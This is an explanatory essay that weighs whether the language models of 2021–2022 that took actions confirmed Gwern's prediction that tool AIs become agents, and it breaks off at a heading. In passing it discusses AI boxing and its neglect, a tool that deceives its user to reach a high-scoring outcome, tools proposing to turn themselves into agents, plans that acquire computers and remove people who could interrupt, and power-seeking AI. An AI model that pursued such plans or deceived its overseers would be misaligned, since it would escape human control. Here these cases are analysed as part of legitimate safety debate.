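# Did the tool-using language models of 2021–2022 confirm that tool AIs get turned into agents?

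## Tool AI, agent AI and language models that act

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a text. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the end. Between December 2021 and October 2022, several groups of researchers connected language models to a search engine, a kitchen robot, a web browser and Wikipedia. Software turned some of the models' text into actions. These systems bear on an older dispute over whether people would keep advanced AI as an adviser or let it act.

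### Karnofsky's distinction

The terms of the dispute over tool and agent AI come from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012 (Karnofsky, 2012). In it, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. One of his objections was that the institute simply assumed such an AI would be an agent pursuing a goal. He thought it could instead be what he called a tool.

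Google Maps was his example. As he understood the program, it scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The driver can follow the route, change the settings to get another, or ignore it. Nothing in the program works to get the driver onto a particular road, so there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone. A self-driving car, by contrast, would compute the same route and then drive it.

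Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, its probable results and which other actions also score well. An agent instead executes A. He argued that programmers can choose which second step to write wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution. IBM's Watson, for example, acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

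He concluded from this that a tool ought to be "our default picture" of how highly capable AI will work. He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did, while getting better at one task after another. He also suspected, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence itself consists of listing possible actions and scoring them, which a program can do without executing any of them.

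Karnofsky's replies to two objections matter for what came later. The first objection was that a tool needs data, and collecting data is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could have a fixed, safe set of simple actions, such as queries to Google's programming interface, and that people could stop checking some steps once experience had shown that they worked. This fairly describes a program that searches the web, and it makes the border between tool and agent blurrier than the Google Maps example suggests. The second objection was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He treated this as a matter for security measures against reckless builders. Four years later, the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, broadened that worry into a prediction that people would convert tools into agents because agents earn more and perform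 better.

A tool AI computes an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. An agent AI carries out the actions it selects without a person approving each one. These definitions leave out the idea of maximising, which describes some software badly.

### Why GPT-3 looked like a tool

Eight years after Karnofsky's post, OpenAI's GPT-3 seemed to fit the first of those descriptions. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe it as a network with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained only to predict text. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, based on everything before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its pieces: p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂), and so on.

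To use the model, a person writes a prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. The prompt may contain a plain instruction, or a few dozen worked examples followed by an unfinished one. The model's parameters don't change, and its only effect on the world is some words on a screen, which a person reads before deciding what to do.

GPT-3 did not fully fit Karnofsky's description of a tool. His tool shows its reasoning and its runner-up options, which was a good part of why he thought it safe. Brown and colleagues concede that GPT-3's decisions are not easy to interpret. They also looked beyond pure prediction, writing in their section on limitations that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions". They list reinforcement learning, a training method explained below, among the promising next steps. So at least some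 of the people who built GPT-3 had systems that act in mind in May 2020, nineteen months before OpenAI published one.

People wrote the text GPT-3 learned from, usually with some aim, and predicting such text well means predicting what a person with that aim would write next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that language models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, without being human-like in any general sense. Gwern likewise remarks on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning purely by prediction. But GPT-3 on its own could only write about an action such as booking a flight, not carry it out, so it was a tool by the test of who carries out the action.

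### The action loop

Getting a language model to act requires little besides the model. Usually it runs in an action loop, in which the model reads the state of an environment and writes a command, ordinary software executes the command, and the result goes back to the model as more text. As an invented example, a user might ask how old the architect of the Carrow Point lighthouse turned in the year it opened.

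1. The software gives the model a prompt containing the question and the state of a browser, which so far shows an empty page.
2. The model continues the text with the line "Search: Carrow Point lighthouse". At this stage the line is only text.
3. The software recognises the line as a command and sends the query to a search engine. The page that comes back gives 1871 as the opening year and Edith Marl as the architect.
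4. The software adds the page to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the model writes "Search: Edith Marl". No programmer could have written that command in advance, because the name came from the first page.
5. The software runs the second search and adds the result, a biography with a birth year of 1832.
6. The model writes "Answer: 39". The software recognises this as the command that ends the loop and shows the answer to the user.

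No person approved either search. An engineer could have made the software pause before each query until a person approved it or ran it themselves, which is called putting a human in the loop.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of an agent. At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. It chooses the action using a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the context so far, (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ). A language model is already close to this, since it assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far. If the observations and actions are written as text, the model can choose the next action by predicting the next line. Some designs keep the whole history in the prompt, while others start each step afresh with a short summary.

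The loop also shows that the steps Karnofsky described as separable can be joined again. If one programmer can replace an instruction to execute with an instruction to display, another can change it back, and with a language model neither has to modify the neural network.

How much such a system can do depends on which commands the software will execute. The model in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) could send queries to Microsoft's search engine Bing and follow existing links. It could not fill in forms, so it could not edit a Wikipedia article, and any text that was not a valid command had no effect.

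### How a model comes to write usable commands

Training a model only to predict ordinary text does not teach it which commands a particular browser accepts. Researchers can address this with further training or a well-chosen prompt. The systems of 2021 and 2022 used five methods between them.

Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, trains a model to copy recorded human actions. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser the model would use, and trained GPT-3 to produce the command the person had given at each point. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the prototype "copies how humans research answers to questions online". A model trained this way is unlikely to become much better than the people it copies.

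A reward model offers a way past that limit. It is a second model, trained on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score that fits their choices. In the version that Nakano and colleagues used, if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted probability that people will prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). If A scores one point higher than B, about 73% of judgments should therefore favour A.

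Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to obtain a higher reward. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the higher-reward ones become more likely. The reward may come from a reward model or from a much cruder rule, such as giving a robot 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing.

Best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, uses the reward model without any further training. The system generates n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 64 answers per question. This method takes more computing time because the model has to do the whole task n times for each answer it delivers.

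Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this by including a handful of worked examples in the prompt, with the steps spelled out. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With an ordinary prompt, the model answers 27. When the prompt includes a worked example, the model subtracts 20 to get 3, adds 6 and answers 9. The method improved results only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

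Reasoning of this kind produces text but no action. Yao and colleagues object that it relies entirely on what the model has already absorbed, so a false "fact" in an early step can spoil every step after it. But it was a small step from writing out reasoning to writing out actions. One of Wei and colleagues' worked examples ends in a plan for a robot: find the energy bar, pick it up, find the user, put it down. Two of Wei's co-authors, Brian Ichter and Fei Xia, were also on the team that connected a language model to a real robot later that year.

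### The four systems

Four systems make up the evidence in the dispute:

- WebGPT (OpenAI, December 2021) is a version of GPT-3 that searches the web through a text-only browser and then writes an answer with references.
- SayCan (Google and Everyday Robots, April 2022), which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe, uses a language model to help choose each step that a mobile robot takes to carry out a request in a kitchen.
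- ACT-1 (Adept, September 2022) carries out typed requests by clicking, typing and scrolling in a web browser.
- ReAct (Princeton and Google, October 2022) is a way of prompting a language model so that it mixes written reasoning with commands, such as searches of Wikipedia.

WebGPT, SayCan and ReAct are better documented than ACT-1. All three have research papers that report experiments, whereas the main source for ACT-1 is a company announcement, Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), which consists largely of sped-up demonstration videos and in which the company promises technical detail later. Adept also differed from the organisations behind the other systems. Clark (2022) described it in his newsletter as a new start-up formed by researchers who had left Google Brain.

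In 2023 a user of the online forum LessWrong asked, in a post titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, whether Karnofsky or Gwern had been right. One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning because people were turning generative systems into agents as fast as they could and there was "a ton of economic value" in doing so.

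That reply combines an observation, that people were building systems that act, with an explanation of why they were building them. The explanation is harder to establish, and it is what Gwern's 2016 prediction was about. The pressure explanation is that OpenAI, Google, Adept and the Princeton researchers built these systems because a system that acts is worth more, or answers better, than one that only advises. The curiosity explanation is that they built them because the question interested them or served some other research aim, such as making a model's statements easier to check, and that they would have done so whether or not there was money in it. The dispute is over which explanation fits the four systems, and so whether they confirm the prediction.

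## The prediction that tool AIs would be turned into agents

Karnofsky's post drew its first reply within a week. Most of the early argument was about whether a very capable tool would be as harmless as Google Maps. Gwern's 2016 essay is mainly about whether people would leave their tools as tools, even if they could. Parts of that argument also appear in the earlier replies.

### Replies to Karnofsky, 2012–2014

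In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, imagined the list of plans a superintelligent tool might show its user. The list could start with many ways of killing everyone, continue with many ways of lobotomising everyone, and never reach a plan a person would accept. Armstrong granted that even this list would be useful, because the designers could see what the tool had misunderstood and correct it.

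The Singularity Institute's own answer was *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (June 2012), in which its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that "show the user a plan" is a short instruction in English but very hard to program. The software has to work out what the user wants, predict the results of each plan, choose among far more plans than it can check, and explain its choice. The explanation alone is a serious problem. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of continuations, and people cannot check that a proposed DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. If the designers instead have the software score plans by how good the user will find the outcome, it may tell the user something false to bring about an outcome that scores well.

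Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move parts, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without anyone's approval. People notice the software that talks to them and overlook the rest. He argued that software acts without approval because, more often than not, "human advice is either too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit". This outlined the economic argument four years before Gwern's essay.

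Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) has almost the same title as Gwern's essay but makes a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand, those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and could be put to work. So for almost any goal, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent with that goal". One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would stop. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be one that makes it an agent. Another reply conceded that this was a toy case and that the question was how far it generalised. Two other comments came closer to what happened later. One described the move from question-answerer to tool to agent as the natural course of automating any process. The other asked how anyone would keep people from making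 a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, discusses planning inside a tool. In the passages Gwern quotes, a programmer gives the software a test of success and leaves it to search for something that passes. A sophisticated program may also plan the search itself, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. Such a plan could begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who might interrupt. Bostrom thought that if agent-like behaviour might appear by accident anyway, the designers would do better to build an agent openly, since they could then see more easily which criteria determined its output. He also argued that software that learns new tasks by itself would be a great advantage, because ordinary software could never cover all the tasks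 in a modern economy, some of which would change before programmers had finished.

### The economic argument

Gwern argues that tools lose to agents both in the market and in intelligence. The "want" in his title, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is a figure of speech. In Armstrong's argument, the tool itself proposes being turned into an agent, whereas in Gwern's, people turn tools into agents because agents are more useful to them.

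The market argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. However large s is, the result cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), because the rest of the process takes as long as before. Gwern applies this to a program for high-frequency trading, with a human overseer who accounts for half the delay in each decision. Here p is 0.5 and the limit is 2, so even an instantaneous program would make the firm's decisions only twice as fast. (Gwern also says that speeding up a step that takes 10% of the time can raise output by at most 10%. That is really the saving in time, and output would rise by about 11%.)

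An example shows why this amounts to a prediction about the future. Suppose a decision takes 10 seconds, 5 for the software and 5 for the person.

| Speed of the software | Time with the person | Time without the person | Speed gained by removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 10 s | 5 s | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.5 s | 0.5 s | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.05 s | 0.05 s | 101 times |

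The person works at the same pace throughout, but keeping that person goes from slowing the work by a factor of 2 to slowing it by a factor of 101. Gwern infers that firms may eventually replace the overseer with an AI, even one that is worse in many other respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

The same could be true of mistakes. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which each player is a person with a chess program. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and the person picked among the moves it suggested. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and since then people have mostly just prepared openings. People who only supervise also lose the skill they need to supervise well, as drivers who follow satellite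 navigation do.

Trading and chess suit the argument unusually well because both produce a clear score quickly, so a firm or a player can tell when the person has become a hindrance. This is much harder to tell in legal advice, for example, and a client may want a human name on the letter anyway. Amdahl's law also concerns only speed, and a person who asks one question a day gains little from getting the answer five seconds sooner. The argument is strongest where a task has many steps and somebody has to approve each one. It is weaker if the person checks only one decision in fifty, but a system that carries out the other forty-nine unchecked is already close to being an agent.

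Gwern then argues that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute for them. For example, people who use image recognition want to find a particular photo again more than they want a low error rate on a test. Investors want the profit more than excellent advice about which share to hold for a few microseconds, and drivers would rather be taken to their destination than given good directions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the photo and share examples almost word for word and describes the shift to agents as "driven by inexorable economic incentives".

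"Inexorable" overstates Gwern's claim. He expects buyers to prefer agents systematically "unless they're considerably worse", and he lists things that "may slow or stop" their adoption: legal regulation, peculiar local circumstances, fear of rare disasters, and worry about failures that strike many machines at once, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones. He adds that the pressure to adopt agents will always be there. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the prediction hard to refute, because if agents don't spread, one can still say that the pressure exists and something is holding it back. The essay also sets no date. A fair test therefore has to look for direct evidence of the pressure, in what people paid for and the reasons they gave, rather than rely on the number of agents.

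Some readers treated the economic argument as the whole case. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites Bostrom and Gwern for the worry that the incentives to give a specialised tool more general abilities would be too strong to resist. It adds that the temptation would be strongest if several organisations were competing. It doesn't mention Gwern's second argument, which he considered more important.

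### The performance argument

Gwern's second argument is that the ability to choose actions also makes a system better at a tool's own job of answering, predicting and classifying. This is meant to rule out the possibility that agents are only faster and cheaper, in which case tools might survive by giving better answers that some buyers would wait for. He arranges the evidence by the level at which the choices occur.

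The first level is a single computation. A neural network can use a mechanism called attention to concentrate on the parts of the input that matter most, which has improved machine translation and image recognition. Some networks also control how long they compute, so they run longer on hard cases than easy ones. Their designers add a small penalty for each extra round, because otherwise the network would continue for as long as it could. Gwern also includes in this level networks that read from an external memory or query a database.

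Engineers normally decide before training which examples a network will see in each round and how large a correction it will make after an error. A second learning system can instead make these decisions during training.

At the third level, the system chooses its own data. If a collection has 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, the network learns almost nothing from another dog photo, and a system that can ask for cats will learn faster. Statisticians have worked out how large the benefit can be in simple cases, such as finding an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the system can check whether any given point is above or below the threshold. Locating the threshold to within an error ε takes on the order of 1/ε random points. A system that picks each point itself can halve the remaining interval every time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) points. For an error of one in a thousand,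 that is roughly ten points instead of about a thousand. Real problems are seldom this simple, but choosing data can still help because most data points are far from the boundary the system is trying to find.

The fourth level is the design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. Engineers had mostly made these choices by trial and error, and by 2016 some were training networks to make them.

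Only the fifth level is action in the outside world. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's laboratory DeepMind. It first learned to predict the moves in a database of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, because it met positions that no human game contained. He also describes a robot arm that has to learn to grip. A record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system limited to that record would have nothing to learn from. A system that can try a movement, observe the result and try a better one can learn to grip. Records of human experts are also incomplete, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so never show how to recover from them.

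Gwern concedes that systems which make their own choices are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and may need more data in some respects. He claims that they still end up better, and that their lead probably grows as computers improve and tasks get harder.

The argument's weak point is its broad use of the word "action", which covers things as different as choosing which training examples to study and sending an email without permission. If attention also counts as action, then GPT-3, the standard example of a tool, was already acting before anyone connected it to anything, because it is built around attention. Gwern similarly suggests in a note that Google Maps may be a "secret agent", because Google constantly tries out changes on users and keeps those that increase traffic and revenue. If that is right, hardly any commercial software is a tool, so there is no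 need to predict that tools will become agents.

A narrower version of the claim avoids this. In his summary, Gwern lists external software, large databases and the Internet among the resources that a system could learn to use in order to reason better. An experiment can settle whether a system gives better answers when it can decide what to look up, and looking things up is action in the ordinary sense.

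### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to take no action except to communicate its answer, so it can do anything a tool can do and has other options too.

In symbols, let T be the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) open to a tool and A the set open to an agent. Let V(π) be the quality of the answers that policy π produces. Since A contains everything in T,

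max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T.

An agent has more options than a tool, and the best choice from a larger set of options cannot be worse than the best choice from a smaller one. This argument is correct, but it shows only that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. Gwern notes that a reader could accept it and still think the two equally intelligent. His case that agents are better relies on the examples above.

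The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while engineers work with whatever their training produces. Gwern's two conditions are that the system has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and that, where they do help, it looks far enough ahead for the eventual benefit to outweigh what it loses by exploring.

A hypothetical 100-question quiz shows what happens when the first condition fails. A tool answering from memory gets 20 of the 50 obscure questions and 40 of the 50 easy ones right, for a total of 60. The same model with a search engine gets 30 of the obscure questions right, but only 25 of the easy ones, because unreliable web pages lead it to change answers it had right. Its total is 55. The proof guarantees that a better policy exists, and here the obvious one is to search only for the obscure questions, which would score 70.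 But the model has to learn to tell the two kinds apart, and until it does, the tool scores higher.

The proof also has unstated conditions. The agent and the tool must have the same underlying ability. If engineers spend part of a fixed budget on teaching a model to use a browser, the agent may no longer differ from the tool only in having more options. V also has to include everything the buyer cares about. A bank might value an assistant more because it cannot move money, even if it would use that power wisely. In that case, the option to act lowers the system's value even if the system never uses it. The fear of rare disasters, which Gwern allows for in the economic argument, is a concern of this kind.

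### Which parts date from 2016

Gwern has revised the essay since 2016, and a passage can only count as a prediction if he wrote it before the events. Some passages can be dated by what they mention. The remark about how well GPT-3 imitates agents dates from 2020 or later. Gwern mentions GPT-4, which came out in 2023, in a note about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. He writes there that raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong. He also added one of the commercial examples later. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a person would watch with one that used reinforcement learning, and the project's lead author said in a May 2019 talk that it was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

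Other parts of the essay are safer to treat as predictions. Everitt and colleagues cited it for the economic argument in May 2018, three and a half years before OpenAI published WebGPT. The performance argument draws mostly on research from 2016 and 2017, including work on systems that query search engines and databases. This is weaker evidence, because a paragraph added later could also cite old papers. Still, it would be odd for someone writing after GPT-3 to rely almost entirely on examples of image classifiers and game players.

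One sentence in the current summary calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This fits how OpenAI and others later trained models, first on text and only afterwards, if at all, with reinforcement learning. The sentence shows real foresight if Gwern wrote it in 2016, but it is a correction if he added it after GPT-3. Nothing in it indicates when he wrote it, so it is safer to leave it out of the prediction.

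The same caution applies to the claim, made in a comment beside the GPT-3 remark, that imitation learning is also a form of reinforcement learning. There is a technical case for this, but if copying recorded behaviour counts as reinforcement learning, so does GPT-3's training on human text, and the prediction about method could hardly be wrong. Here, "reinforcement learning" means only learning by trial and error.

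### Five claims that can come apart

The prediction bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

1. People will build agents out of tools. This is the easiest claim to satisfy, because among thousands of programmers somebody will try almost anything. It would count against the claim if capable tools were available for years, connecting them to other software was cheap, and their makers still kept them as advisers. It would also count against it if agents did arrive but came from a separate line of research and owed nothing to existing tools. Software that acts without asking is not enough, since Yudkowsky could already point to plenty of it in 2012.

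2. Economic advantage will drive the change. Here the motive matters as well as the result. Evidence against it would be builders who had no product in view and gave other reasons at the time, funders who showed no interest in whether a system acted, or customers who preferred the version that only advised. A system slower and dearer than the person it was meant to relieve would also be a poor fit. Evidence in favour would be firms removing the approval step where it held them up, and investors paying more for systems without one.

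3. Acting will improve answers. A fair test compares the same model with and without the ability to act, and gives both the same training and computing time. If the tool does as well, the claim fails. There is also a subtler way for it to fail. Suppose a fixed program runs one search for every question and hands the results to the model, and the answers improve just as much as when the model chooses its own searches. The benefit then comes from the extra information, and the model's freedom to choose has added nothing.

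4. Reinforcement learning will be the means. Gwern's summary describes agents as "autonomous reinforcement-learning AIs", so this belongs to the prediction, although the economic argument would survive without it. The claim fails if builders get good agents by imitation learning or by prompting alone and find that reinforcement learning adds little.

5. Agents will displace tools. This is the most ambitious of the five and the slowest to test. It would count against it if tools kept their customers for years after comparable agents went on sale, or if people kept approving each step when they could cheaply have stopped. Eric Drexler, for one, argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically. A handful of research prototypes can say very little about it either way.

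The pressure explanation of the systems of 2021 and 2022 depends on the second and third claims, and also on builders having made these systems act because they expected better answers. Acting may well improve answers without being the reason anyone built a system that acts. If a researcher connects a model to a search engine out of curiosity and finds that it answers better, the result confirms the third claim but doesn't support the second. A benefit that builders discovered afterwards cannot have motivated them at the start, though it may explain why others followed.

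### Carlsmith's separate reasons

Like Gwern, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith expected agents. In April 2021, eight months before WebGPT, he circulated a report titled *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Part of its argument is that people will have strong incentives to build systems that use an understanding of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He put the chance of this at 80%, assuming such systems become possible and affordable by 2070.

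Carlsmith gave three reasons. The first is that agents are useful, because many of the tasks people want done involve pursuing an objective over many steps. This is close to Gwern's economic argument, though Gwern also stresses speed. The second is that, with the available techniques, training a general agent and then giving it the task may be the easiest way to get the job done, even when the task doesn't strictly need an agent. This reason requires only that agents be more convenient to develop, whereas Gwern argues that they perform better. A laboratory could therefore build agents even if no customer asked for them and they gave no better answers.

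His third reason, which has no counterpart in the economic argument, is that planning might emerge as a by-product of training a sophisticated system for something else. Agents would then exist even without economic pressure or curiosity. This is closer to Bostrom's worry about the search inside a tool.

Carlsmith's 80% concerns systems far more powerful than a model with a browser, ones that would outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy. The systems of 2021 and 2022 therefore bear on it only indirectly. His third reason also explains less about them than it might seem to. A language model may well learn to write out a plan without anyone having aimed at that, but engineers still have to build the action loop deliberately.

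## The case that the systems of 2021–2022 confirmed the prediction

People who think events confirmed Gwern's prediction have mostly argued it in short forum comments. Two of the boldest appeared on LessWrong, one in 2022 and one in 2023. Neither makes a full argument, but together they include three facts that could support one: attempts to make language models take actions began soon after GPT-3, several groups made such attempts, and hardly anyone refrained.

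### Claims of confirmation in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, readers of the forum discussed whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 "out of the box" by connecting it to the web. Boxing an AI means cutting it off from the outside world, so that it can affect events only through what it tells people. One commenter answered that OpenAI did not yet have an AI capable enough to need a box. Another concluded that the organisations likely to build very capable AI don't practise boxing anyway. Someone replied that saying so would mean admitting that "tool AIs want to be agent AIs and boxing was always irrelevant".

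According to a remark in the same discussion, DeepMind's competing work was even more alarming than WebGPT from this point of view. The remark probably refers to a system DeepMind described in February 2022, which learned to operate a computer by keyboard and mouse. It could take a wider range of actions than WebGPT, and DeepMind relied on reinforcement learning to train it. But DeepMind built it to control computers, so it is a better example of an agent than of a tool turned into one.

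The 2023 comment replied to someone who thought language models showed surprisingly little agency, and it listed evidence to the contrary. As the commenter recalled it, within a few weeks of GPT-3's release, in June 2020, somebody had connected the model to a command line (a window in which typed text runs as instructions to the computer) and tried to make it work by itself. Google's conversational model LaMDA and others then gained access to the live internet, and start-ups such as Adept followed. By 2023 OpenAI had set up hundreds of plugins, which connect its models to outside services, and its models could browse the web and run code. The commenter concluded that this had happened "exactly as predicted" and attributed it to "competitive and economic pressure."

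The list also includes Sydney, the internal name of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. The software developer Simon Willison reports Gwern's guess that Microsoft rushed it out to get AI-assisted search to market before Google. If the guess is right, Sydney fits the economic argument better than anything else on the list. But it came out after all four systems, and racing to release a chatbot is not quite the same as racing to let one take actions.

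In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, the commenter who judged Gwern's prediction to be winning likewise pointed to the economic value of agents. One participant in the thread imagined asking a robot to fill a cauldron and having it do so without flooding the room. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had used this task in 2017 to illustrate how hard it is to give an AI a goal that it won't pursue to absurd lengths. Another participant asked whether SayCan wasn't already an early example of such a robot. This exchange was about how easily people can instruct an agent. It helps Gwern's case only indirectly, because buyers would presumably pay more for a robot that understands plain requests.

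### How soon the attempts came

The dates are the most solid part of the case. *The Agent Turn*, KubeDojo's online history of language models that act, gives the dates for WebGPT, ReAct and the ChatGPT plugins. The table counts from May 2020, when Brown and colleagues published GPT-3.

| Date | Event | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | A user connects GPT-3 to a command line | 1 |
| Mid-2021 | Facebook publishes a chatbot that writes its own search queries | about 13 |
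| December 2021 | OpenAI publishes WebGPT | 19 |
| January 2022 | Google publishes its paper on LaMDA, which can look things up on the web | 20 |
| April 2022 | Google and Everyday Robots publish SayCan | 23 |
| September 2022 | Adept announces ACT-1 | 28 |
| October 2022 | Princeton and Google publish ReAct | 29 |
| March 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins for ChatGPT | 34 |

These dates are good evidence that people would build agents out of tools, since they did not spend years using GPT-3 only as an adviser. The builders also started with general text predictors that OpenAI and others had already trained, so most of these systems are converted tools.

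Supporters can add that people built agents without waiting for proof that they would work. In a 2023 discussion of AutoGPT and similar programs, which run a language model in a loop until it reaches a goal, one participant who expected agents to have a large advantage conceded that "basically none of them have worked". People kept building them anyway. According to the pressure explanation, they did so because even a small chance of a working agent was worth a lot. That is plausible, but people also persist with things that don't work because they find them interesting.

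The speed is weaker evidence for the claim about economic advantage. The attempt in June 2020 needed only one person with some spare time, and it would be strange if nobody had tried. LaMDA's paper came about 19 months later, which only loosely fits "not long after". Plugins, the first item in the table that large numbers of paying customers could use, took nearly three years. The models may not have been good enough before then. Still, if the pressure to turn tools into agents was strong from the start, it took a while to produce something people could buy.

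### How many groups made them

Facebook's chatbot came about six months before WebGPT, and OpenAI's paper doesn't cite it. One model read the conversation and wrote a search query, a search engine returned documents, and the chatbot used them in its reply. Unlike WebGPT, it could not start further searches or click on links. But if OpenAI's team was not following Facebook's work, two large companies arrived at much the same idea separately.

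People outside the large companies were also giving language models tools. South Park Commons' *The Near Future of AI is Action-Driven* gives the example of Sergey Karayev, who demonstrated GPT-3 with a Python interpreter in September 2022, a few days before Adept announced ACT-1. The interpreter, which runs code, let the model do exact arithmetic and request data from other services.

Supporters find the number of groups that made language models act persuasive. Suppose, for illustration, that five groups each had a one-in-five chance of doing this for some reason of their own. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would do it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five did it, a common cause would be a much better explanation, and the obvious candidate is that acting makes a model more useful.

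This argument has two problems. The first is that nobody chose the five groups in advance. If a hundred groups could have tried, about twenty would have done so on the same assumptions, and looking only at those twenty makes the result seem remarkable. The second is that the groups were less independent than their names suggest. Google took part in LaMDA, SayCan and ReAct, and it owned DeepMind. Adept's founders came from Google Brain, and SayCan's team overlapped with the one behind chain-of-thought prompting. One critic of WebGPT expected it mainly to lead more people to pursue the same direction, and named Adept as a company that seemed to be doing something similar. If that critic was right, some of the later systems are partly consequences of the earlier ones.

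A common cause need not be economic, either. GPT-3 had just become available to everyone, and the next step was fairly obvious. New Savanna's blog post *I called it. Adept intends to make it so* (April 2022) recalls its writer's July 2020 comment about GPT-3, which was that machines have a hard time learning the natural world but computers are their native environment. If an outside observer could see this within two months of GPT-3's release, researchers at several laboratories could too, and they might all have wanted to try having models use computers for reasons unrelated to customers.

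The number of groups adds to the evidence that people would build agents, and makes it unlikely that WebGPT was one team's eccentric project. The number is weaker evidence about why the groups built them.

### How little held them back

OpenAI gave its model a browser despite its public commitment to safety, and according to one participant in the LessWrong discussions, other groups let models use a command line. Another participant's remark that boxing "was always irrelevant" refers to how little laboratories debated such steps. Before 2020, one could have imagined that they would allow internet access only after long debate.

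WebGPT could follow links but not fill in forms, and this limit did not rule out changes to the sites it visited. Following a link normally sends the website a GET request, which asks for a page and by convention changes nothing on the site. One commenter objected that many sites ignore the convention, and that browsers had cut back on opening links in advance because doing so had logged users out and deleted their files.

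OpenAI seems to have been even more careless with its later plugins. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* reports that anyone could reveal more than 80 unannounced plugins by removing one parameter from a request. People could then use those plugins, because the only checks ran on the user's own machine, where the user could bypass them.

All this supports the claim that people will turn tools into agents, since caution was one of the few things that might have stopped them. Supporters also want to infer that the pressure was strong enough to overcome caution, which requires that there was some caution to overcome. Someone who knew of WebGPT in advance and had encouraged it wrote afterwards that the case for risk had seemed very weak, and that a strong case would have made the project less likely. Even a participant who thought reinforcement learning with a browser was one of the worst directions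 for AI to take didn't consider GPT-3's connection to the internet risky in itself. Another complained that people worried about AI had never campaigned for boxing, which left the large laboratories free to ignore it.

OpenAI may therefore have gone ahead because it saw little danger. In that case even a mild commercial or scientific motive would have been enough. Gwern had said that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents. Neither did much to slow it in 2021 and 2022, so we can't tell from those years whether economic pressure would have overcome them.

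### Herd's argument from subgoals

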